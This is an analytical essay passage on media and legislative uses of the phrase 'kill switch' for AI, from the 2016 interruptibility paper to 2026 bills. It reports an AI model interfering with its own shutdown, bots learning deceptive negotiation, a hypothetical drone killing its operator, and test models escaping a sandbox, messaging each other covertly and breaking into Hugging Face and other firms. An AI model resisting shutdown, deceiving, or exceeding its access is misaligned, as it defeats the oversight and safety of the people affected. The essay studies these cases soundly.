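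*Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Orseau and Armstrong from Google DeepMind and Oxford, studied how AI systems that learn by trial and error to collect rewards may learn to avoid being interrupted. In its example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns an average of 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot will tend to stay inside even though its owner cares more about the boxes outside.

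Orseau and Armstrong wanted learning methods that avoid this bias, so that in the long run the system acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Two common methods estimate the value of an action by adding the immediate reward, r, to an estimate of what comes next:

- Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best next action)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the next action the system actually takes)

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When a person interrupts the system, they force its next action. Sarsa includes that action in its estimate, but Q-learning does not. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning therefore already has the property they wanted, provided the system explores enough, and that Sarsa needs only a small change.

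TechRadar's *Don't panic* reported that Google was building a "kill switch" for dangerous AI, which would let people turn off superintelligent systems "no matter how big their egos get". Popular Science's headline, *Google Considers Making A "Big Red Button" To Stop Dangerous A.I*, added that the button was for emergencies. But the paper behind these reports consists of definitions and proofs, and assumes the button exists. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) called the newspapers' description misleading, because "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge". The challenge is to train a system that doesn't learn to avoid the switch.

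The reporters had some excuse, because Orseau and Armstrong themselves wrote of pressing "the big red button" and discussed the fear that a superintelligent system would resist being shut down. They answered that fear with a proof about an ideal learner that no real computer could run. Even in that proof, the button doesn't always work. At step t, the chance that pressing it has any effect is 1 − 1/log(t + 1), or about 86 per cent after 1,000 steps and 93 per cent after a million, if the logarithm is natural. The proof allows for failures because constant interruptions could keep the learner from exploring. Such a button would not meet ISO's requirement that an emergency stop work at all times.

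Reporters could have used the more accurate description in Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016), which presented the work as a way to interrupt learning systems repeatedly without the systems learning from the interruptions. TechRadar made AI sound much more capable than it was in 2016, but also called the news "comforting". Its readers could have concluded both that superintelligent machines were near and that Google had them under control.

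### Facebook's chatbots

In June 2017, *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) described chatbots that Facebook had trained to negotiate. Two bots had to divide books, hats and balls that were worth different amounts to each bot. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people and then improved through practice. During practice, the researchers updated only one bot in each pair, because updating both "led to divergence from human language". The paper says little more about this divergence, but Facebook's blog post added that the bots had "developed their own language for negotiating".

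*How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI* (Sneha, 2017) traces how the story of Facebook's bots spread. On 14 July, the website Co.Design asked in a headline whether people should stop AI from inventing languages that humans can't understand. It printed some of the bots' odder exchanges, in which one bot repeated "to me" over and over, and reported that Facebook had decided to make them use plain English. The next day, Elon Musk called AI an existential risk. Two weeks later, news outlets around the world reported that Facebook had shut the system down.

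Many reports about Facebook's chatbots repeated each other. Most Indian outlets took the story from the news agency IANS, which cited Tech Times. Tech Times had linked to Inquisitr, which had borrowed the bots' conversation from Co.Design. IANS also said the incident came a few days after a public quarrel between Elon Musk and Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, although Facebook had published the research more than a month before the quarrel. According to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), the Sun asked "Are machines taking over?" and an Australian television channel spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency".

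Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, told the fact-checking site Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." He said that by the newspapers' standard, every AI researcher shuts down AI whenever they stop a job on a machine. His team wanted bots that could talk to people, so when some bots stopped using English words as people do, the team ended those experiments and rewarded the bots for proper English. A Facebook spokesperson gave the same reason in eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*.

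"Shut down" was not quite false. Mark Wilson, who wrote the Co.Design article, told Sneha that the researchers had probably switched the bots off for a moment to reprogram them. But the phrase misleads by implying that something had gone wrong, since readers expect news to be worth reporting and stopping a program otherwise wouldn't be.

The coverage also gave a poor idea of what the bots could do. In negotiations with people, the version with the most sophisticated training reached a deal only 57 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for pairs of people. But Lewis and colleagues also reported that some bots had learned to deceive, pretending to want a worthless item so that they could "compromise" later by giving it up. A reporter who wanted evidence that AI was becoming more capable could have accurately led with that finding.

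Corrections came quickly. Dhruv Batra, another of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" on 31 July, and The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) reported two days later that the BBC had assigned a technology reporter to the story. The Independent amended its article to explain that the researchers had not acted out of fear, but its headline still begins *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017), so people who read only the headline don't see the correction.

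### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a drone trained to destroy anti-aircraft missiles. A human operator had the final say, but the drone got points only for destroying missiles. "So, what did it do? It killed the operator," Hamilton said, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023). He said that when its trainers took away points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower the operator used to give it orders.

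None of this had happened, even in a simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) reported the Air Force's explanation that Hamilton had described a thought experiment from outside the military. The error began before journalists spread the story. Hamilton had said "We were training it in simulation", and the Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, wrote of "one simulated test" in its summary, a passage Willison (2023) preserved on his blog. Reporters could have asked the Air Force before publishing, but they had the story from a senior officer and his hosts.

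Hamilton's drone, like Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse robot, loses reward when humans intervene, so it finds a way to avoid intervention. But the robot only has to learn that going outside brings less reward, while the drone has to work out that its orders come from a particular person, that the person can die, and that the orders travel through a tower. Paul Scharre, an expert on military AI, told DefenseScoop that learning systems often do surprising things, but that this rarely involves a higher understanding that leads them to turn on their controllers. He gave the example of a program that avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game. The thought experiment was a reasonable warning about badly chosen rewards, but reporting it as a test made the drone's understanding seem real too.

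The Royal Aeronautical Society soon corrected its summary, and Hamilton admitted he "misspoke". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, still thought "the damage was done", because people who already distrusted the military decided the incident could have happened. Pluralistic's *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee* claims, without giving figures, that the story got much more attention than the retraction. It also points out that a drone clever enough to outwit its operator would be a powerful weapon as well as a dangerous one.

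### A licence, a promise and a test

In February 2024, researchers from the University of Cambridge and elsewhere published a paper on how governments could regulate the chips that run AI. One idea was the renewable chip licence described earlier. Slashdot, a technology news discussion site, headlined its summary "Scientists Propose AI Apocalypse Kill Switches". "Kill switch" is a fair name for a licence that can disable a chip remotely, although the paper also allowed for an expired licence to only slow the chip down. "Apocalypse" is harder to defend because, according to the account in The Register that Slashdot reprinted, the switches were meant to keep people from using chips maliciously, rather than to stop machines from rebelling.

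The headline also left out most of the paper, including its proposals for a global register to help combat chip smuggling, a rule that several parties must approve risky training, and a plan to give more computing power to people who would use it for good. One Slashdot reader objected that the licence was really digital rights management, the technology that sellers use to control what buyers do with a product. Others quoted films in which computers start wars. These readers are not a representative sample, but their comments show that the headline made some people think of Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

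At a summit in Seoul that May, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Fortune reported that tech companies had agreed to an AI kill switch to prevent *Terminator*-style risks. The word "switch" made the promise sound like a device, but it was a voluntary policy, and the companies would judge for themselves when it applied. They could keep the promise without having any means of stopping a model already in use.

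In May 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had interfered with its own shutdown in seven of 100 test runs, despite instructions to allow it. Live Science reported in its headline that the model had refused to shut down. This was true of the seven runs, and the result deserved attention, because a safety control that fails 7 per cent of the time is a bad one. But the headline gave no sign that the model had allowed the shutdown in the other 93 runs. The word "refused" also suggests a deliberate decision.

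### How a story grows

The simplest way news reports change a statement is by leaving out its condition. The companies in Seoul said what they would do if they could not control a risk, but the headline reported that they had agreed to a kill switch. Headlines have little room for conditions, but omitting them often changes the meaning. A promise to abandon a model if it proves too dangerous doesn't imply that anyone expects to build such a model.

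News reports can also present a thought experiment or a test as a real-world event. Hamilton described his thought experiment on stage as a simulation, and headlines about a "killer" drone followed. The reports on o3 were much closer to the truth, since a real model had taken a real test, but "refused" could equally describe a model that customers were using. Such stories are not always exaggerated. In 2026 a test did lead to a real-world event, when the models that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face.

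Finally, reporters can present a routine stop as an emergency. Facebook's researchers ended an experiment that wasn't giving them what they wanted, as researchers often do. Reporters could make this frightening without inventing any facts, by putting the strange conversation next to the words "shut down."

Hype about AI often starts with researchers and companies. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, argues that developers contribute to it by the way they describe their work, and that journalists can hardly be expected to be more exact than the developers are. The "big red button", the bots' "own language" and the drone simulation all support her argument, because each phrase or claim came from the people whose work or speech the press was covering.

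The table shows which parts of perceived power the coverage inflated and whether anyone corrected it.

| Story | What the coverage inflated | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptible learning systems, 2016 | What AI can do; how much harm it can cause | Other researchers objected in 2017 |
| Facebook's chatbots, 2017 | How much harm they can cause; how far they act on their own | Rebuttals within days; The Independent changed its text but not its headline |
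| Air Force drone, 2023 | All four parts | Denial and corrected summary within days |
| Chip licences, 2024 | How much harm AI can cause | None known |
| Seoul pledges, 2024 | How much harm AI can cause | None known |
| Shutdown test of o3, 2025 | How far it acts on its own; how hard it is to stop | None known; the headline was true of some runs |

Only the stories about the drone and o3 made AI seem harder to stop than the evidence justified. The other four showed people firmly in charge: Google had a button, Facebook had switched its AI off, scientists had a plan for the chips, and the companies had agreed on a switch. This fits the suggestion that talk of kill switches can make AI seem both more dangerous and easier to stop. Critics have a weaker case when they say the press makes AI look unstoppable than when they say it makes AI look dangerous.

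### How common such stories are

Six hand-picked cases can't show how often reporters exaggerate. Several of these became well known because fact-checkers debunked them, whereas accurate reports don't get rebuttals. Measuring the frequency would require comparing a random sample of news reports about stopping AI with their sources. Nobody appears to have done this, but researchers have analysed the tone and themes of AI news in general.

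The largest recent study suggests that American and Canadian reporters write negatively about most subjects, and not especially about AI. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, collected 8,924 articles about AI that 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East published between January 2022 and September 2024. They added 4,000 articles from the same searches that were mainly about other subjects. They then used two language models to classify each article as positive, neutral or negative and to identify the lesson it conveyed.

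In North America, an article about AI had a 33 per cent chance of being negative, compared with 13 to 15 per cent in the other regions. But the chance was 41 per cent for North American articles about other subjects, so coverage of AI was slightly less negative than the rest of the news there. North American articles about AI were also 15 percentage points more likely than those from the other regions to convey a lesson about caution, but the gap shrank to 5 points when Piper and Pearman allowed for the generally negative tone of North American news.

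Older studies also found plenty of positive coverage of AI. Piper and Pearman note that, before chatbots became popular, reporters wrote far more about productivity and efficiency than about ethics. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that American coverage shifted towards ethical concerns such as bias and surveillance, while Chinese state-aligned media hardly mentioned risks.

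A report's tone doesn't show whether it is accurate. TechRadar's cheerful report on Google's kill switch was wrong but might well count as positive, while an accurate report of a break-in by AI agents would count as negative. Piper and Pearman's articles also end in September 2024, so they can't show how reporters covered the incidents and kill-switch bills of 2026.

The numbers help put the famous cases in proportion. If each of the 12 news organisations had published 20 seriously distorted stories about AI in that period, the total of 240 would be less than 3 per cent of the 8,924. The words that most distinguished the lessons of North American articles included "greed", "exploitation", "bias" and "risk". We usually blame people for greed and exploitation, which suggests that many of the warnings in AI news concern what companies and governments do with AI, rather than machines that nobody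 can switch off.

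## How lawmakers, campaigners and their opponents use the phrase

The phrase "kill switch" hardly appears in the main proposals from California, Washington and London. It can refer to almost anything, and lawmakers have to define what they want people to do. Supporters, opponents and reporters added the phrase in titles, press releases and letters, some to show that AI is dangerous and others to show that the proposed law is dangerous.

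### California's "full shutdown"

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which was meant to prevent catastrophes involving the largest AI models. The bill would have required developers to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", defined as stopping the training of a model covered by the bill, the model itself and all its derivatives (copies and modified versions), as far as the developer controls them.

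The bill covered models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered versions of these models that cost more than $10 million to adapt. Before training began, the developer had to have the shutdown capability in place and describe in writing when it would use it. When shutting a model down, the developer had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

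This requirement is fairly undramatic. A company that runs a model on servers it controls has to be able to stop the programs on those servers, and the bill did not require any special device in the model itself. But *The brewing storm over California's AI bill* (Albergotti, 2024) said that large models would have to "include a kill switch, so that they can be instantly turned off". "Include" suggests a part inside the model, and "instantly" is faster than "promptly".

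Opponents of the bill used the phrase more. On 2 August Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, wrote to Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill. Wiener had called the requirement an "emergency shutdown", and the firm replied that he had conceded it was a kill switch. It argued that kill switches are pieces of code that hackers can exploit as easily as regulators can, much like backdoors in encryption.

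That argument is persuasive largely because it calls a kill switch a backdoor. A backdoor is a deliberate weakness in a program, but a company can often stop a program on its own servers without adding anything to it. The firm also argued that every developer would need a kill switch because nobody can know before training whether a model will be covered, though a developer about to spend $100 million on computing could probably predict this.

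The best-known objection came four days later, when the Stanford computer scientist Li (2024) warned in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm the* that the kill switch would "devastate the open-source community". She meant people who work with open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run. Li argued that programmers would hesitate to build on such a model if they feared that somebody would delete it.

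A full shutdown did not involve deleting anything, but Li's fear had some basis. According to Andreessen Horowitz, the version of the bill then under discussion let California's attorney general ask a court to order a model's deletion. That power was separate from the bill's requirement for a shutdown capability.

A better argument against the shutdown requirement was that it could in effect ban the release of large open models, because a developer can't stop copies on other people's computers. Whether SB 1047 required developers to stop such copies depended on the words "controlled by a developer". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that an amendment of 20 June applied those words to derivatives, including unmodified copies, but not to "a covered model". Opponents could therefore read the bill as requiring developers to stop open models they no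 longer controlled. But in *Dear Fei-Fei*, Marcus told Li that the requirement did not apply to models outside the developer's control.

Brookings counts the scope of the kill switch among the provisions that opponents misrepresented, but calls Li's claim "more ambiguous" than a plain misrepresentation. That seems fair. After the final amendments added the missing words, nobody could reasonably claim that the shutdown requirement would destroy open models. Apart from the shutdown requirement, the bill might still have discouraged some developers from releasing open models, because a jury could have decided that publishing a dangerous model without restrictions showed a lack of reasonable care.

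Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress had sided with Li and urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, though the veto doesn't show that the argument about kill switches persuaded him.

In this dispute, talk of kill switches mostly made the government and the big developers seem powerful, whereas the critics assume that such talk makes AI seem powerful. A student who read Li's article would have pictured somebody getting into her computer and deleting the program she was working on, but would have had no reason to think the program was dangerous. Li complained that the bill did nothing about bias and deepfakes, and she wasn't trying to frighten anyone about rogue AI.

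### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House of Representatives. The phrase "kill switch" appears only in the bill's short title. The main section is headed "Shutdown-capability standard and graduated deployment-corrections framework with respect to certain technology".

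The bill would cover a company only if it runs an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at US cloud prices, and offers that system to others through a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned a combined total of at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

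A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from producing output, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency, would write the detailed rules within 90 days. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring less drastic measures, such as slowing the system down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

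The Secretary could order a company to act after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, which kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
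- The system conceals "a capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its weights.

Critics who dislike language that makes AI sound autonomous have more reason to object to this list than to the title, since even a jet ski can have a kill switch but it can't conceal an intention. The drafters needed some way to describe software that evades its monitors. They could have written "output or activity that a monitoring mechanism fails to record because of the system's own operation", but that is less vivid and would also cover ordinary software faults, which they presumably wanted to leave out.

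"Kill" poorly describes what happens after an order, because the company must preserve the model's weights and engineers could start it again. "Switch" fits the company's own controls better than the government's power. An emergency stop takes a single action, but under the bill an official must establish what happened and consult two others. A company would have up to 15 days to report an incident, and the bill doesn't require it to use its own controls in the meantime.

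Supporters and opponents have both described the bill in ways that don't quite match its text. The sponsors announced it in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), which includes statements from advocacy groups. Lieu also defended it in an August article, *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch before disaster* (Lieu, 2026). The opposing view appears in the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab* (Charles, 2026), a piece for the conservative website Townhall.

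| Description | What the text provides |
|---|---|
| Companies must be able to throttle their systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu) | Throttling is only something the Secretary must consider requiring |
| "Restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do" (Lieu) | The order must be proportionate, but the Secretary need not try a milder step first |
| The government could act on a "credible risk" of catastrophe (Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation) | An incident must already have occurred, though it need not have hurt anyone |
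| The government could shut AI down "on a whim" (Charles) | The Secretary must find that an incident has occurred, consult two officials and report to Congress |

"On a whim" is the least accurate of these, but it points to a real weakness. A company that disagrees with an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary who issued it to reconsider, and if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can then go to a federal appeals court. It must obey the order in the meantime, and the penalty for refusing can reach $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations.

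### Whether the bill covers the break-in

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out a problem with the definition of an incident, which covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The models that hacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time, and one of them was a model OpenAI had not released.

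The bill does contain this exclusion, but it is arguable whether it covers the break-in. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an environment is no longer controlled once the models have escaped it. A government lawyer could argue that the test legally ended when the models reached another company's servers. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the bill does not define "other structured testing", and that the company described the whole incident as part of an internal evaluation.

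The bill also excludes unreleased models, because it covers only systems that a company offers to others. Read literally, it excludes models that came on the market this year too, because they had no revenue last year. The Secretary could solve that problem by changing the definitions of covered companies and systems. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that officials would also decide which incidents the bill covers, but the text doesn't give them that power, so Congress would have to change the exclusion for tests.

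Lieu's office nevertheless wrote that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents". The other incident was the temporary suspension of two Anthropic models in June, after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on them. The department acted because researchers had found a way round one model's safeguards, and that discovery doesn't clearly fit any of the four kinds of incident. The bill would have required both companies to have shutdown controls for their commercial models, but it might not have let the government order a shutdown in either case.

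The dates suggest an innocent explanation. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. The sponsors had probably settled most of the text before they knew about the event they later used to promote it. They also had a good reason to exclude tests. Developers put models in situations where they might resist a shutdown, and if every case of resistance counted as an incident, developers would have a reason to test less. Congress could keep the exclusion and still cover the break-in by specifying that the exclusion ends when the system gains unauthorised access to somebody else's computers.

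By the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. According to Broadband Breakfast, his influence was growing because House Democrats had elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November. He was also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

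A rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a new version that would keep state laws with stronger protections. Lieu had said he would reject a bill that prevented states from going beyond federal standards.

### "Already too powerful" but "not exotic"

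The title of Lieu's August article seems to confirm what critics say about the phrase. It calls AI "already too powerful", suggests that disaster may be coming and presents a kill switch as the remedy. Editors often write such titles, so the wording may not be Lieu's.

The passage about kill switches is the calmest part of the article. Lieu writes that the switches "are not exotic" and that factories, subways, power grids and jet skis all have them. He adds that the owner of a stolen iPhone can erase it remotely and that the government can order contaminated food off the shelves. These comparisons make both the switch and the need for one sound normal.

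Lieu's descriptions of AI make it sound powerful, and would do so even if he never mentioned a kill switch. He calls advanced models "relentless" and says they will stop at nothing to complete a task. He contrasts an AI agent with his son, who would come home without milk if the price had gone up rather than rob a bank to make up the difference. He also argues that the break-in should scare people more because the model wasn't malicious. The press release likewise quotes his warning that AI systems can "go rogue" and "even resist human intervention".

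The jet ski and food recall comparisons apply to different parts of the bill. A jet ski's cut-off resembles a company's own ability to stop a system, while a recall resembles a government order to withdraw a product. Although people don't call a food recall a kill switch, it is the more useful comparison because it shows why officials need rules and evidence before they act, and why a shutdown affects customers who did nothing wrong.

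Lieu's strongest argument for the bill doesn't depend on how powerful AI is. He points out that in June the government had to use a trade law not designed for AI emergencies, and had no formal options between doing nothing and a shutdown that affected users around the world. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he writes. Even someone who thinks AI is overrated could agree, because officials who panic about a weak system can also do a lot of damage.

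Several of the bill's supporters preferred to talk about driving a car. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast", and that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers from those who can't. Carson spoke of hands on the wheel and a foot near the brake. The press release includes both this language and the stronger "kill switch", so it may appeal to businesses that want to sell AI as well as to voters who have just heard about rogue agents and may want more than brakes.

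The press release also uses the 86 per cent figure from the AI Policy Institute's poll. Lieu's office wrote that voters support "requiring this exact kind of guaranteed shutdown capability", and in August Lieu wrote that they support requiring AI companies to maintain it. But the pollsters' statement about an off switch did not mention companies or a legal requirement, and the poll predated the bill.

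The exaggeration matters most for the other half of the bill, which covers the power to order a shutdown. Connor Leahy of ControlAI said in the same press release that Americans "overwhelmingly support" giving the government that power. Many Americans may support it, but the off-switch statement did not mention government orders.

### Britain's "last-resort powers"

The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the British amendment described earlier, which would let the government shut down AI systems and data centres in an emergency. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow regulations to give a minister these "last-resort powers", but it does not use the words "kill switch".

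In one respect this proposal is closer to a real emergency stop than the American bill, because data centres would have to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, set up secure communications with the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. The minister could also act on a catastrophic risk before any disaster happened. To limit abuse, the minister would have to explain an order to Parliament within seven days, and the High Court could cancel requirements or award compensation when the minister stepped in to enforce the rules.

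The amendment also applies whether the AI system acts "through autonomous or non-autonomous means". A minister could therefore use it against criminals who ran an ordinary program from a British data centre, if that program met the bill's broad definition of AI. But Computer Weekly's headline, *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, mentioned only rogue systems, so readers could easily have missed this more ordinary purpose.

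ControlAI helped write the proposal and promoted it under the more memorable name. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* also says the amendment could be the first law to define superintelligence. That overstates the text, which only lists "systems described as 'superintelligent AI'" among the dangers that ministers would have to consider in regular reports. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, wrote on X that Britain is not truly sovereign on AI if it can't "pull the plug" during an emergency on its own soil.

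Eleven other MPs, including Labour and Conservative members, supported the amendment. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed his own. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* joked that the "fear-based marketing" of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had backfired by prompting such laws.

The UK government rejected the idea of a kill switch on 11 September. Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue*, quotes the Cabinet Office as saying Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". According to a BBC report cited in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government mainly objected that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere.

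The remark about turning AI off is a better reply to the nickname "kill switch" than to the amendment itself. Sobel had proposed a power over data centres in Britain and the systems they run, not a way to turn off AI in general, and the government already knew how to close buildings such as data centres. The nickname made the proposal sound like a claim that one button could stop AI everywhere, which the government could easily dismiss.

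The argument about other countries is much stronger, because a British order would not stop an attack from a data centre in Texas. The Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, also thought a switch in one country would be largely ineffective unless the plan included AI providers and the wider infrastructure. But the power could still be useful. If the attack came from a data centre in Leeds, closing it could help a great deal, so it would be odd to reject the power only because it doesn't reach other countries.

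Monitor's headline says that the British Parliament rejected the switch, although the article explains that Parliament had not yet voted.

In October the government proposed its own changes to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment, tabled on the 19th, to help the government learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticises a new government clause that would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products and penalise them for not complying. Smith complains that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine the clause.

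### What a short name gains and loses

The main argument for "kill switch" is that people can understand and remember it. No newspaper would put "graduated deployment-corrections framework" in a headline, and few voters would ask their representative to support one. Voters also need to know roughly what a proposal is before they can judge it, and "AI Kill Switch Act" gives a better idea of the bill's contents than "FRONTIER Act" or "Great American AI Act", the title of the draft that came before it.

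A vivid name also helps scrutiny by attracting opponents and reporters. Newspapers covered Sobel's amendment widely, though it had little chance of becoming law. Smith complained that the government's broader powers, which had no nickname, had received too little attention.

The phrase is inaccurate in a different way for each bill. In California it suggested that somebody could delete a program from its users' computers. In Washington it leaves out the milder measures and the long procedure before a government order, and in London it suggested a power over AI in general. It also brings films to mind. Charles asked in his headline whether the American bill was a "Skynet panic", and Yona's legal explainer, *Bipartisan Bill Seeks 'Kill Switch' for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*, began with *The Terminator*.

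Sponsors can make the name less misleading by explaining it straight away. Lieu could have written, "The AI Kill Switch Act would make the biggest AI companies keep the controls they need to slow or stop their systems, and let the government order them to use those controls after a serious incident." That sentence would fit in a press release and correct most of the misunderstandings.

Avoiding the phrase works less well, because other people may use it anyway. California's bill required a "full shutdown", and Wiener called it an "emergency shutdown". His opponents still wrote "kill switch", as did reporters and Brookings, which was defending the bill against misrepresentation. If a sponsor chooses a duller name, an opponent may use a livelier one and be the first to explain what it means.

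## Whether the phrase overstates what AI systems can do

The critics' third premise is that hearing "kill switch" leads people to overestimate how powerful AI systems are. Whether that is true depends on which systems people have in mind, and on the date. In 2023, AI models broke into other companies' computers without being told to only in fiction. By the end of 2026, several developers had reported that their own models had done it.

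### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had got out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The test measured how well they could attack computer systems, so OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse such work and had left off safeguards that its public products have. Nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face, but they identified it as a possible source of the answers to the test and broke in to get them.

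According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own programs on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

The models acted quite independently. OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), explains that many copies of the prototype were supposed to work alone but found ways to leave each other messages. The copies divided up the work and asked each other for help, and OpenAI says they took dangerous actions "that no human directed".

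However, the attack was disorganized. The copies got in each other's way, and some refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical. Many kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had found the answer they needed, because they wrongly believed the test would also check how they had found it. The attack did not improve their scores.

The models' behaviour also depended heavily on the missing safeguards. OpenAI later found that giving a model the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could make it over 100 times less likely to break into systems during this test. People overestimate the ChatGPT on their phone if they conclude from the break-in that it is likely to do the same.

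Most of these details come from OpenAI, which might want its models to seem impressive. But Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to OpenAI's models. OpenAI also had outside security experts check its account of what the models did.

### Similar incidents at other developers

The news led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic notified all three organisations, and the two it managed to contact had not noticed anything. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026.

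These models had not escaped from anything. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the tests. Their instructions were to break into a fictional target, and when they came across real companies, they mostly mistook them for part of the exercise. The models got in by basic means and found no complex weaknesses.

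How the three models responded to signs that their targets were real is more relevant to the kill switch debate. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised that it had reached a real company and continued the attack. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then reasoned that it was not. The newest, a research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped without anyone telling it to. Anthropic takes this as a hint that more advanced models behave better, but warns against concluding much from three cases.

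In August, Meta said that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service during a test. Meta explained that Irregular had given the model internet access by mistake (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Google had three similar cases but did not publish them until a newspaper asked. Willison (2026) quotes Google's account that the model ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real.

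The OpenAI case is therefore the strongest evidence that AI agents can get past controls people have placed on them. The others mainly show that agents can do real damage when someone leaves a system unsecured and tells them to attack. A chatbot can't do that, but it is closer to an accident caused by careless use of a tool than to AI rebelling against people.

### What the British tests measured

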